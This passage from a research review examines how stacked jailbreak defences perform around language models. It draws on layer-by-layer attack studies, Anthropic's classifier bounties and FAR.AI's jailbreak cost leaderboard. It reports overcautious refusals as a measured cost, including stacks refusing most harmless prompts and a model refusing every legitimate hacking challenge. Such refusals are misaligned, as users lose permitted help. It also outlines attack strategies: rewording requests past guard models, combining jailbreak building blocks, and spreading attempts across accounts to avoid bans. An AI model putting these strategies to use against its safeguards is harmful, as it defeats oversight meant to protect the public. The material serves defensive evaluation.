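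One of the three, feature squeezing, runs the classifier on the original image, on a copy with fewer colours and on a smoothed copy. If the answers differ too much, it rejects the image. Its designers expected the two alterations to complement each other, because reducing the colours removes small changes to many pixels and smoothing removes large changes to a few. In their own test with fixed attacks, the detector told attacked images from clean ones 99.74% of the time. He and colleagues beat it on every image they tried, with these average distortions:

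| Defence | Handwritten digits | Small photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Smoothing | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Fewer colours | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Detector that combines both | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On the digits, fooling the combination took 23% more distortion than fooling its stronger part. On the photographs it took less. This is odd because an image that gets past the combined detector will usually also fool the classifier after colour reduction. The search against colour reduction alone probably missed some smaller changes. Any measured distortion is only an upper limit on what an attacker needs, since a better search might find a smaller change that works.

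Another combination was closer to a stack of safety filters. It joined three detectors from different research teams and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. Together they raised the distortion from 0.11 to 0.18, still too little for a person to see. He and colleagues suspected that images made to fool one detector often fooled the others too, and checked:

| Images made to fool the detector that reads | Fooled the image detector | Fooled the inner-layer detector | Fooled the final-layer detector |
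|---|---|---|---|
| The image itself | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| The classifier's inner layers | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| The classifier's final hidden layer | 21% | 18% | 100% |

The final-layer detector was almost redundant, because it caught at most 8% of the images that got past either of the other two. Those two detectors were more complementary, and each caught about half of the images that got past the other. This diversity gave little protection because the attacker could search directly for images that all three detectors would miss, though it would have looked useful in a test with fixed attacks.

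Meng, Su and colleagues disputed the general conclusion in *Ensembles of Many Diverse Weak Defenses can be Strong*. Their approach, which *ATHENA* (2020) also describes, trains a separate classifier for each of many image transformations and combines the predictions, for example by majority vote. They agree that two or three transformations are rarely enough against every kind of attack, and rely on a large and varied collection. A stack of safety filters usually has only a few layers, and any one of them can block without a vote.

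Language models needed a similar test. Nasr and colleagues tuned several general search methods and used human attackers to counter the design of each defence, but they tested the defences one at a time.

### Seven layers around a small model

Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked a whole stack as well as its parts. They protected Vicuna, in a version with 7 billion parameters, and then repeated the work with a Llama 2 model of the same size. Both models date from 2023. The stack had seven layers:

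- a likelihood filter;
- a simple statistic that looks for unusual tokens;
- a probe that reads activations from the middle of the model;
- a probe that reads activations from an early stage;
- a guard model with 8 billion parameters, which checks both the prompt and the response;
- a priming prompt, which adds instructions that encourage the model to refuse;
- a perturb-and-vote layer, which works like SmoothLLM.

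They set the thresholds of the filters and probes to block about 1% of a separate collection of ordinary instructions.

The attacker was an automated search for fluent prompts, which tried a median of 720 prompts per request on 100 harmful requests. It had access to the model's token probabilities and to the layers' verdicts, which users of a commercial chatbot normally don't see. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran it separately against the bare model, each layer alone, four pairs of layers and larger stacks. They ran each search three times with new random choices, so each system faced 300 searches.

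Searches against a defended model started with the final prompts from the search against the bare model. This head start could make the attack success rate slightly higher on a defended model than on the bare one, even if the defence did not make the model more vulnerable.

### One layer at a time

The table compares this adaptive attack with two fixed tests, one with a single ready-made string of gibberish added to the request and one with the request undisguised.

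| Layer around Vicuna | Adaptive attack | Fixed gibberish | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 32% | 7% |
| Priming prompt | 75% | 13% | 3% |
| Early probe | 75% | 32% | 3% |
| Token statistic | 74% | 32% | 7% |
| Middle probe | 73% | 29% | 3% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 0% | 7% |
| Perturb and vote | 65% | 5% | 3% |
| Guard model | 3% | 0% | 0% |

Only the guard model made a large difference against the adaptive attack, although someone who ran only the gibberish test would conclude that four of the seven layers work well. The perturb-and-vote layer had a small but real effect. 43 attempts succeeded only when it was absent, and 15 succeeded only when it was present. The other five layers left the success rate within the margin of error for the bare model.

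The likelihood filter blocked every prompt with the gibberish string and none of the fluent ones. The middle probe blocked 89 of the 100 plain requests, so it could detect harm in ordinary wording, but it blocked none of the 300 prompts that the adaptive search produced. The guard model blocked between 96% and 98% of prompts in each of the three tests.

### Three ways to ask whether layers fail together

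To test whether an attacker can get the same harmful requests past each of two layers, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each layer separately and compared the lists of requests that succeeded. But both layers can be vulnerable on a request even if no single prompt gets past both. For example, an attacker might get the request past a guard model with gibberish and past a likelihood filter with a story, but still have no prompt that works on both.

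The joint-miss formula applies only to a separate question, whether two layers fail on the same prompt. Testing this requires sending identical prompts to every layer.

Neither measurement shows what gets through the assembled stack. An attacker facing the whole stack may find prompts that attacks on the separate layers missed, and some layers change what later layers receive. Finding out requires attacking the assembled stack, which Alotaibi and Ahmed also did.

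### How well an attack agrees with itself

Two layers may be vulnerable on the same requests only because some requests are easier to get an answer to than others. For the same reason, even two runs of an attack against a model with no filters will mostly succeed on the same requests.

Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore measured that agreement as a control. The three runs against bare Vicuna, compared in pairs, had correlations of 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, with a mean of 0.620. At a success rate of 74%, a correlation of 0.62 means two runs get different results on about 15 of the 100 requests, compared with about 38 if every request were equally hard.

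For the fifteen pairs of layers that exclude the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. No pair was distinguishable from the control. Ten were below 0.620, and the highest exceeded it by only 0.026, much less than the spread among the three control values. Without the control, these correlations would look like strong evidence that the layers share weaknesses. The highest correlation was between the two probes, which were the pair most likely to share a weakness because they read the same model and were trained on the same examples.

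The six pairs that include the guard model had correlations between 0.014 and 0.110. These low values are weak evidence of diversity, because the guard model stops almost everything and so leaves too few failures to compare.

The layers did not fail independently either. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated the difficulty of each request from how often the bare model answered it. Holding difficulty fixed cut the average correlation among the fifteen pairs from 0.585 to 0.171, a fall of 71%. In a statistical model that estimates difficulty from all the results, difficulty accounted for 83% of the correlation. These results fit well with Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that separately written programs fail together because some inputs are hard for everyone.

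*Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble* (Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the study, argued instead that the layers fail together because they all surround the same model, so adding more varied layers would not help. It found correlations between 0.30 and 0.75 in all fifteen pairs it could measure. But it ran each search only once, so it could not compare those correlations with how closely repeated runs of the same attack agree. Alotaibi and Ahmed also discovered that, in an earlier version, layers that never intervened could share the same random choices and so replay the same search, which made them look more alike than they were. After fixing both problems, they no longer needed the shared model to explain their data, but they could not rule it out.

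### The same prompt through every layer

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested whether the layers fail on the same prompts. They collected the 800 final prompts from one run of each of the eight searches and sent every prompt to each layer and to the bare model.

| Layer | Prompts blocked, of 800 | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.5% |
| Likelihood filter | 0 | 73.5% |
| Early probe | 0 | 73.5% |
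| Token statistic | 7 | 72.8% |
| Middle probe | 30 | 71.1% |
| Priming prompt | 0 | 71.3% |
| Perturb and vote | 0 | 57.0% |
| Guard model | 786 | 1.4% |

The likelihood filter and the early probe both admitted all 800 prompts, so Vicuna gave the same answers as it would have given with no defence. Their correlation with each other was therefore exactly 1, as was their correlation with the bare model. This doesn't show that the two very different methods share every blind spot, because neither blocked anything.

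Most of the other correlations had the same cause. For 18 of the 21 pairs, each layer's agreement with the bare model's results predicted the pair's correlation to within 0.04. When two layers hardly ever intervene, the correlation between them reflects where the developer set the layers' thresholds. Finding this out would only require running the same prompts with no defence.

Among the shared prompts, leaving out the guard model, those the search had found against a particular layer succeeded against it 71.7% of the time, and those found against other systems succeeded 69.5% of the time. He and colleagues saw this kind of transfer between image detectors as a reason combinations stay weak. Here it has a simpler explanation, since an attacker who faces an inactive layer is attacking the bare model and has nothing specific to adapt to.

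### What got through the assembled stack

For each combination, Alotaibi and Ahmed compared the measured success rate with a rate predicted from the attacks on single layers. For the prediction, they counted a request as reachable only if the search had succeeded on it against each layer alone.

| Combination | Attacked as a whole | Predicted | Best layer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven layers | 2% | 2% | 3% |
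| Six layers, without the guard model | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| Likelihood filter and token statistic | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Two probes | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Middle probe and priming prompt | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| Token statistic and perturb and vote | 66% | 59% | 65% |

The full stack let through 7 of 300 attempts, and the guard model alone let through 9. That difference is far too small to show that the other six layers helped. It doesn't show that they were useless either, because the guard model left so few attempts for them to stop.

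None of the four pairs beat the better of its two layers. This is limited evidence against stacking, because most of these layers had no measurable effect by themselves, and adding one ineffective filter to another should not help. No pair combined two layers that each stopped most attacks, which is the combination a developer would most want to know about.

The six layers without the guard model did somewhat better. The attack succeeded against them 57% of the time, compared with 65% against the perturb-and-vote layer alone, although the margins of error overlap. Based on the separate measurements, the expected rate was 47%, so the improvement was less than half as large as expected.

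In every combination except the full stack, the measured rate was clearly higher than the prediction. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to interactions between the layers, but the randomness of the search may explain much of it. Two runs against bare Vicuna each succeed on 74% of requests, but with a correlation of 0.62, both succeed on only about 67%. The same method would therefore predict that stacking two layers that do nothing lowers the success rate by seven points. For the four pairs, the measured rate exceeds the prediction by seven to nine points. The six-layer prediction counts a request only if all six searches succeed, so chance failures should lower it further.

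Whatever the cause, a developer who estimates a stack's strength from separate tests will probably overestimate its safety. A failed search for jailbreaks can be just as misleading. In the earlier version of the study, a direct attack found no prompt that got past a six-layer stack without the guard model, but in the later version the attack succeeded 57% of the time against a similar stack.

### A different attack, a different strongest layer

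Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried a second kind of attacker, a language model that read the protected model's replies and rewrote its own prompt. Its budget was a median of 24 prompts per request instead of 720, and it succeeded less often against bare Vicuna.

| Layer around Vicuna | Automated search | Attacker model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Priming prompt | 75% | 7% |
| Perturb and vote | 65% | 19% |
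| Guard model | 3% | 19% |

The guard model let through about six times as many attacks from the attacker model as from the automated search, although the attacker model had a thirtieth of the budget. The automated search had wrapped requests in jailbreak language, which the guard model was good at detecting. The attacker model instead reworded the request itself until the guard model classified it as harmless.

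Against this attacker the guard model was hardly better than no defence, but the priming prompt, which had been useless against the automated search, cut the success rate by two-thirds. With a larger budget, the attacker might have overcome the priming prompt too. Still, if a developer had tested only one kind of attack, the choice of attack would have determined which layer looked strongest.

A real attacker could try both attacks. If an attempt counts as a success when either one works, 76% of attempts succeed against bare Vicuna, 76% against the priming prompt and 21% against the guard model. The guard model is still by far the best single layer, but enough attempts get past it that another layer could help a lot.

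Alotaibi and Ahmed did not run the attacker model against the assembled stack. If the priming prompt stopped two-thirds of the attacks that got past the guard model, about 6% would remain. That is hardly better than the 7% for the priming prompt alone, but the guard model would also protect against the automated search, so the pair could do much better than either layer against someone who tried both attacks. This is the study's most promising case for stacking, but it is untested. Prompts that get past the guard model may also be harder for the protected model to recognize as harmful, so the priming prompt might stop fewer than two-thirds of them.

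The correlations supported the same conclusion with the attacker model as with the automated search. With the attacker model, two runs against the bare model had a correlation of 0.296, and only one of the fifteen pairs exceeded this, by 0.030.

### The cost in false refusals

The full stack refused most harmless requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested it on 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful ones and on 400 from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse.

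| Layer around Vicuna | Matched harmless prompts | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 16% |
| Likelihood filter | 8% | 16% |
| Token statistic | 8% | 16% |
| Early probe | 15% | 17% |
| Perturb and vote | 20% | 31% |
| Middle probe | 26% | 25% |
| Guard model | 26% | 35% |
| Priming prompt | 39% | 86% |
| All seven, predicted | 60% | 90% |
| All seven, measured | 83% | 99.5% |

The predictions treat a prompt as refused if at least one layer refused it when tested alone. This would be exact for veto layers that judge the same text. But the assembled stack also refused 23 of the 100 matched prompts that no layer had refused alone. The priming prompt makes the model more likely to refuse, and the perturb-and-vote layer then runs it on damaged copies of the prompt. Together they can cause a refusal that neither would cause alone, and they also change the activations that the probes read.

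On their own, the layers wrongly refused some of the same harmless prompts, so the predicted total was 60% rather than the 81% expected if their mistakes had been independent. Interactions between the layers added more refusals than this overlap avoided.

A threshold that suits one kind of traffic may also be wrong for another. The middle probe blocked about 2% of the ordinary instructions used to set its threshold, but 26% of the matched prompts went unanswered at that threshold.

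The full stack differs from the guard model alone more in how many harmless prompts it refuses than in how many attacks it stops. The guard model alone let through 3% of the automated attacks and refused 26% of the matched harmless prompts, while the full stack let through 2% and refused 83%. The six layers without the guard model were worse than the guard model on both measures, letting through 57% of attacks and refusing 82% of harmless prompts. A developer willing to refuse that many harmless prompts could instead have made the guard model far stricter.

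### The same stack around Llama 2

Llama 2 refuses much more readily than Vicuna. The automated search succeeded on 14.7% of attempts against the bare model, 1.3% against the guard model, and none of 300 against the full stack.

That perfect score means very little, because with all seven layers Llama 2 also refused every harmless prompt in both collections. It had already refused half of the matched harmless prompts without any extra layers.

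Removing the guard model made the comparison informative again. The remaining six-layer stack let through 6.3% of attacks, again more than the separate measurements had predicted. Its best layer, the priming prompt, let through 5.3% on its own, so the other five layers added no visible benefit.

Other parts of the experiment did not carry over. With so few successful attacks, the three control correlations were too scattered for comparison, at 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171. After two runs, the only control correlation was 0.504 and no pair of layers exceeded it, which would have seemed to clearly confirm the Vicuna result. The third run added the two much lower values, showing that 0.504 was unreliable.

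On Llama 2, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 shared prompts instead of 30, but it barely changed which attacks succeeded because almost all of the blocked prompts would have failed anyway. The token statistic blocked only 295 prompts, but many of those would have worked. Karne likewise found that monitors in Gemma mostly caught requests that the model already refused. A high block rate is therefore poor evidence of protection unless the tester also knows how the model would have responded without the filter.

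The perturb-and-vote layer had the worst result. The search succeeded on 50% of requests with the layer and about 15% without it. Most of this difference came from the prompts the attacker found while searching against the altered copies, which also worked on 42% of requests against bare Llama 2. With the layer in place, the same prompts succeeded 53% of the time. This further rise could be chance, but it would also fit how voting works, since extra copies help the attacker once most of them get a harmful answer. On Vicuna, the layer reduced attack success on identical prompts.

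The 42% shows that the search against bare Llama 2 missed many prompts that would have worked, so the 15% baseline understates how vulnerable the model was.

### How far the results can be trusted

Another language model judged which answers were harmful. When Alotaibi and Ahmed gave it identical answers twice, it changed its verdict on 4.7% of them, so they took the majority of five judgments for each answer. The judge refused to give a verdict on 240 of 8,003 answers, mostly where an attack had worked, and a second model judged 167 of these 240 to be harmful. Counting the refusals as failed attacks would have lowered the success rates by seven to nine percentage points for most layers.

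One of the two researchers also labelled 618 answers, concentrating on the difficult ones, without seeing the automated judges' verdicts. The researcher labelled 494 of them harmful, compared with 402 for the judges. Using the researcher's labels raised the attack success rate by at most six points for any layer, and still no pair of layers without the guard model exceeded the control. Errors of this size cannot explain a fall from 74% to 3%, but they could easily hide or create the small differences between the weaker layers.

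The study tests single-message attacks on two small, old models, using one set of harmful requests. The guard model was slightly larger than the models it protected, whereas guard models for leading commercial systems are usually far smaller than the systems they protect. The guard's strong results against the automated search may therefore not hold for such systems.

Its stack also had only one strong layer, and the other six mostly did little. Luo and Han got much more favourable results, but they used fixed attacks and stacks with several capable guard models. Neither result shows how two such guards would fare together against an adaptive attacker. This is hard to study by measuring correlations between failures, because the strong layers that developers would want to combine produce fewer failures to compare than weak ones do.

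Finally, each attack used one search method throughout. A human attacker could switch methods or work on the layers separately, which can make the total search effort the sum of the effort needed for each layer rather than the product. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organisation FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute, found that a pipeline of safeguards that stopped standard attacks did much worse against attacks that targeted its layers in turn.

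## What tests of deployed models show

Companies that sell access to large models can build stacks with several strong layers, which Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack lacked. These companies can also pay skilled people to attack the stacks, which is called red-teaming. Anthropic has published detailed results for two generations of such a system.

### Two classifiers around Claude

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) placed an input classifier and an output classifier around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was itself trained to refuse harmful requests. Both classifiers were language models trained on synthetic examples, which another model wrote from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden subjects.

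Anthropic invited 405 people to attack this system, told them how it was built, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The attackers had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively participated, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent 4,720 hours in total (uncertainty range 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

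The system also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude's website, which would be unacceptable in a product. A later version used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. It raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. On a fixed set of attacks, it cut the success rate from 86% to below 5%. The paper tested this version only with automated attacks, so the results from thousands of hours of human attacks apply only to the earlier version.

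One report from the bounty programme seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error. The output classifier had correctly flagged the harmful text, but the system still sent up to 128 more tokens. Bhowmik's program likewise broke one defence by wrapping it in another. Each added layer has to be connected to the rest of the system, and testing the layer alone will not reveal a fault in those connections.

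### What the second classifier added

Sharma and colleagues also took a random tenth of the bounty programme's prompts and ran them with different layers switched on.

| Layers in place | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Trained refusals | about 14% |
| Trained refusals and input classifier | 2% |
| Trained refusals and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Even the model without safeguards gave a harmful answer to only 16% of the prompts. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the attackers often changed the meaning of the questions while trying to get them past the classifiers.

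The output classifier stopped three-quarters of the attacks that got past the other two layers. This is good evidence that a second strong classifier can help in a commercial system, but it does not quite answer whether the stack beats its strongest part, because the comparison leaves out the output classifier on its own. If that classifier could have reached 0.5% by itself, the input classifier would have added nothing.

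The comparison also does not hold the false refusal rate constant. An input classifier with a lower threshold might have stopped some of the attacks that the output classifier caught. However, people wrote these prompts to beat the full system. Someone who faced only the input classifier could have concentrated on it and might have succeeded more than 2% of the time.

### One classifier in place of two

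Further red-teaming found weaknesses in the two-classifier design. Cunningham and colleagues report 13 high-risk jailbreaks in 695,000 queries, counting a jailbreak as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight questions. Four of them got answers to all eight, after an average of 27 hours' work. Some attacks exploited the fact that the output classifier did not receive the prompt.

Replacing both classifiers with a single exchange classifier roughly halved the number of high-risk jailbreaks per query. Both systems had the same refusal rate on a public collection of chatbot conversations, so the improvement did not come from a stricter threshold. One classifier that reads the whole exchange may therefore work better than two that each read half of it. But the evidence is thin. The 226,000 queries against the exchange classifier produced two high-risk jailbreaks, compared with about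 four expected at the older system's rate, and that difference could easily be luck. The exchange classifier was also a larger model than the output classifier and cost 50% more to run than the pair.

Some attacks made the model's answers worse. On a test of difficult science questions, two such attacks cut the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 74% to 32% and 49%. An attacker who has to disguise both the request and the response may therefore get less useful help, even after getting past every layer. But this loss of accuracy may not last. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) cites newer research in which it disappears as models become more capable.

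### A probe that calls a classifier

Anthropic's next designs aimed to cut the cost. In the final one, a probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 during every exchange. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to an external classifier, and the system then combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

If the probe gives a score of 2 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 0.65. Neither score can override the other. The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested, with the compute used by the original two-classifier system set at 100.

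| System | Computing cost | High-risk jailbreaks found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the reduction in compute. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find. Nobody got detailed answers to all eight questions. But the final system received only 198,000 queries, far fewer than the earlier system. At the earlier system's rate, that many queries would have produced 1.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, so finding one is not evidence that the final system is more secure.

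The systems also protected different versions of Claude, and not every capable attacker joined the bounty programme. Experts outside the programme used automated tools and considerable effort to find universal jailbreaks for the system that combines a low-compute classifier with a high-compute one.

Cunningham and colleagues contrast the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. But their rebuilt version of the older two-classifier design refused only 0.073% of traffic, so most of the improvement did not come from the probe. The two systems that followed the rebuilt version refused even less traffic than the final system.

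### Joining two different detectors

The most useful industrial test of mixing methods is a smaller experiment by Cunningham and colleagues. They used about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, all by people whose work was not in the training data. They compared a probe with two external classifiers, one about a third the size of the other, and also tested the detectors in pairs. They set the threshold for each detector and each pair to flag 0.1% of the same public chatbot conversations. This allowed a comparison at an equal rate of false refusals, which Luo and Han's tests lacked.

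The probe alone missed about 1.4% of attacks, almost as few as the larger classifier. Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier worked substantially better than either alone. Averaging the two external classifiers helped only modestly, even though that pair used more compute.

This is probably because the probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's scores than the smaller classifier's did. The detectors had learned from similar examples, but the classifiers read the text while the probe read the model's activations. However, the smaller classifier was also the weakest of the three detectors, which put the pair of classifiers at a disadvantage regardless of how similar their scores were.

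These results look better than those for Karne's pairs of monitors, possibly because Cunningham and colleagues took a weighted average of the detectors' scores instead of blocking a request whenever either detector flagged it. They chose the weights using the same attacks they tested on, but equal weights worked nearly as well, so this probably made little difference.

Two limits matter more. The attacks were fixed, so no one was searching for prompts that would fool both the probe and the classifier. Equal refusal rates on everyday chat also do not guarantee equal rates on other kinds of requests. The probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the external classifiers did, so a company with many scientists among its customers might find the combination less attractive.

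### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI has also built its safeguards in stages. Cunningham and colleagues describe a fast first classifier in its GPT-5 system that only checks whether a conversation concerns biology. If it does, a classifier that uses more compute examines the content. Anthropic's first stage instead checks for signs of a jailbreak.

*OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025) reports that in December 2025 OpenAI called its strategy for dangerous capabilities a "layered safety stack". The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 in June 2026 with what it called its "most robust safety stack to date" and, at the US government's request, first gave the model to a small group of partners. OpenAI also verifies some users and reserves a more permissive cybersecurity model for a higher tier of access.

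The newest model still lets some attacks through. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests models with attacks that draw on public red-teaming competitions. In November 2026, it estimated that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of succeeding against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. At 1.4%, 100 independent attempts would have a 76% chance of at least one success. But real attempts are not independent, and a single success in this test is far less than a universal jailbreak.

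### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, tried to estimate the cost of universal jailbreaks so that people could compare companies' safeguards. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from published research and public forums, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together 500 more.

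Each combination went through three rounds of testing against each model, separately for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber requests. It had to succeed on at least half of 8 requests, then at least half of 24 others, then at least three-quarters of all 72 in that domain. A combination that passed all three rounds in any domain counted as a universal jailbreak. The table gives the results from July 2026.

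| Model | Found among 1,000 random combinations | Found among 500 expert combinations | Cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

The first two prices are averages, calculated by dividing what Timm and colleagues spent by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. That calculation is impossible when the number is zero. For Fable 5 and Sol, they instead imagined a careful attacker who screens each combination on 8 requests and tests the promising ones on about 100. The expected cost is roughly

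price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried before one works,

with a correction for combinations that are nearly the same.

Even a test that finds no universal jailbreaks gives an upper bound on how common they are. If 3 in 1,000 combinations worked, a tester who tried 1,000 at random would have a 5% chance of finding none. So after 1,000 failures, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 work, and that random search would take more than 333 tries on average to find one.

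The $14,200 figure is therefore a minimum, and a larger test with no successes would have produced a higher one for the same safeguards. Timm and colleagues give the same minimum for Grok 4.5 in biology, where random search also found nothing. The careful attacker's expected cost is $102 to $206 in Grok's other domains and $307 to $581 in Gemini's. The gap between the strongest and weakest models remains large when all the costs are calculated the same way.

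FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives an even lower price of $24 for Grok in the cyber domain, compared with $206 for the careful attacker. The higher figure includes the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable and adjusts for near-duplicates. Both figures apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so neither is a market price.

### What the price leaves out

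Expertise makes universal jailbreaks much easier to find. Only 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini, the shares were 2% and 46%. The expert had not tailored the combinations to any particular model.

The test also left out adaptive attacks, which learn from a model's replies. Every attack followed a fixed script, including any follow-up messages. Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive methods because they cost too much to run on such a scale, but acknowledge that these methods can be particularly effective against the strongest targets. The price of more than $14,200 for random search is therefore a poor guide to what an adaptive attacker would pay.

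Judging errors could also hide some jailbreaks. The automated judges missed about 24% of the answers that people labelled as successful attacks, and 33% in biology. If the judges missed answers evenly across requests, a biology jailbreak that worked every time would score only 67% and fail the final round. These misses may partly explain the lack of random universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok and Gemini. They probably don't explain the results for Fable 5 and Sol, because people who checked 200 answers from earlier Claude and GPT models found no successful attacks that the judges had missed.

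### The restriction of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5's strong result came after a public dispute about its safeguards. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government cited national security and ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals. Amazon researchers had reportedly prompted the order by finding a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to search software for weaknesses. Anthropic could not separate foreign nationals from other users, so it withdrew the model from everyone.

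Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the jailbreak was narrow. Anthropic had seen it used to find only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release, and none had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had said at launch that narrow jailbreaks would exist.

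Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) took a harsher view, pointing out that Fable 5's guardrails were supposed to prevent its use for cyberattacks. Anthropic and the blog were partly describing different standards. Finding no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours is compatible with someone finding a narrow one within days. How much harm a narrow one allows is a separate question. In one case in Amazon's report, the model went beyond finding flaws and also supplied an exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

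The government lifted the restriction on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access worldwide the next day with an improved classifier. The Decoder reports that the new classifier blocks the technique from Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also flags harmless requests more often during everyday programming, and users had already complained that the original safeguards were too strict. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 about two weeks after this change, so its results do not apply to the version that Amazon's researchers broke. FAR.AI's results also would not include a narrow jailbreak, which by definition fails on most requests in its domain.

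Anthropic called for a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is, and in November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed one. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how widely it works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). It could distinguish a jailbreak that reveals known flaws from one that opens up a whole domain.

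### Why a price gap does not isolate the layers

Timm and colleagues think the strongest safeguards result from more than a year of work on layered defences at Anthropic and OpenAI. That is plausible, but the leaderboard compares whole products. The companies differ in how they train their models to refuse, how much they spend on red-teaming and how strictly they set their thresholds. They also differ in how they monitor users and control access, as GovAI's survey of safeguards describes. Outside testers cannot switch off one layer and leave everything else unchanged.

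Having several layers of safeguards also doesn't guarantee a high score. Companies that host their own models usually add safeguards beyond trained refusals. If Google's probes for cyberattack requests were active in the version of Gemini that FAR.AI tested, they did not prevent universal cyber jailbreaks. Random search broke Gemini in four domains, and cyber was the most expensive to break. The probes may have contributed to that expense, but other differences between the domains could also explain it.

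Trained refusals alone can do well against public attacks. *aiXamine* (2026) scored models from 0 to 100 on how well they resisted three families of jailbreak. Claude 4.5 scored 98.5 and GPT-5 scored 90.2, but the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B scored 99.5. Anyone can run an open-weight model without external filters, so Qwen's score presumably depends on training alone. A high score on a test like this is therefore not evidence that a model's stacked filters are strong. Retraining could remove Qwen's protection, and its developers may have trained it on similar attacks.

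The leaderboard also does not rank models by false refusals, so a very strict filter would score very well on it. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) gave models hacking challenges of the kind security professionals use for training. Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts before taking any action. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 90.6% and solved the remaining 9.4%. These refusals may reflect company policy rather than mistakes, but they deny help to legitimate users as well as attackers.

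GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of the challenges, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it in any domain, so strictness is not the whole explanation either. A developer can pass FAR.AI's test while allowing a good deal of legitimate security work. The comparison does not show whether OpenAI achieved this with better training, a better single filter or a better combination of filters.

### Account bans and rapid fixes

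The paid attackers in Anthropic's tests could keep trying after the classifiers caught them, but an ordinary user who does this may lose the account. If a developer closes an account after 20 flagged prompts, and the classifiers flag half of an attacker's attempts, the attacker gets about 40 attempts per account. At the final Anthropic system's rate of one high-risk jailbreak per 198,000 queries, an attacker would need about 5,000 accounts to find one.

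Bans can also make a weak detector useful. Suppose a monitor flags only 10% of an attacker's prompts, too few to make it a good filter. If detections are independent, it still has a 99.5% chance of flagging at least one of the first 50. A developer can send these alerts to a reviewer without blocking the prompts, so false alarms need not cause refusals. Adding a different kind of detector could therefore make an attacker's search harder even if it barely changed the success rate on a fixed list of attacks.

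The protection is weaker if all the attacker's prompts look harmless to the monitor for the same reason. An attacker can also spread the work over many accounts, or develop a jailbreak on an open-weight model and use the customer account only for the final attempts. Identity checks make new accounts harder to obtain, but they don't prevent an attacker from developing the jailbreak on another model.

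Rapid fixes limit how long an attacker can use a jailbreak. If a jailbreak takes weeks to find and stops working after a few days, fewer attackers will find the search worthwhile. Anthropic began keeping customer data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks of Fable 5, a change that it said hurt its relations with customers.

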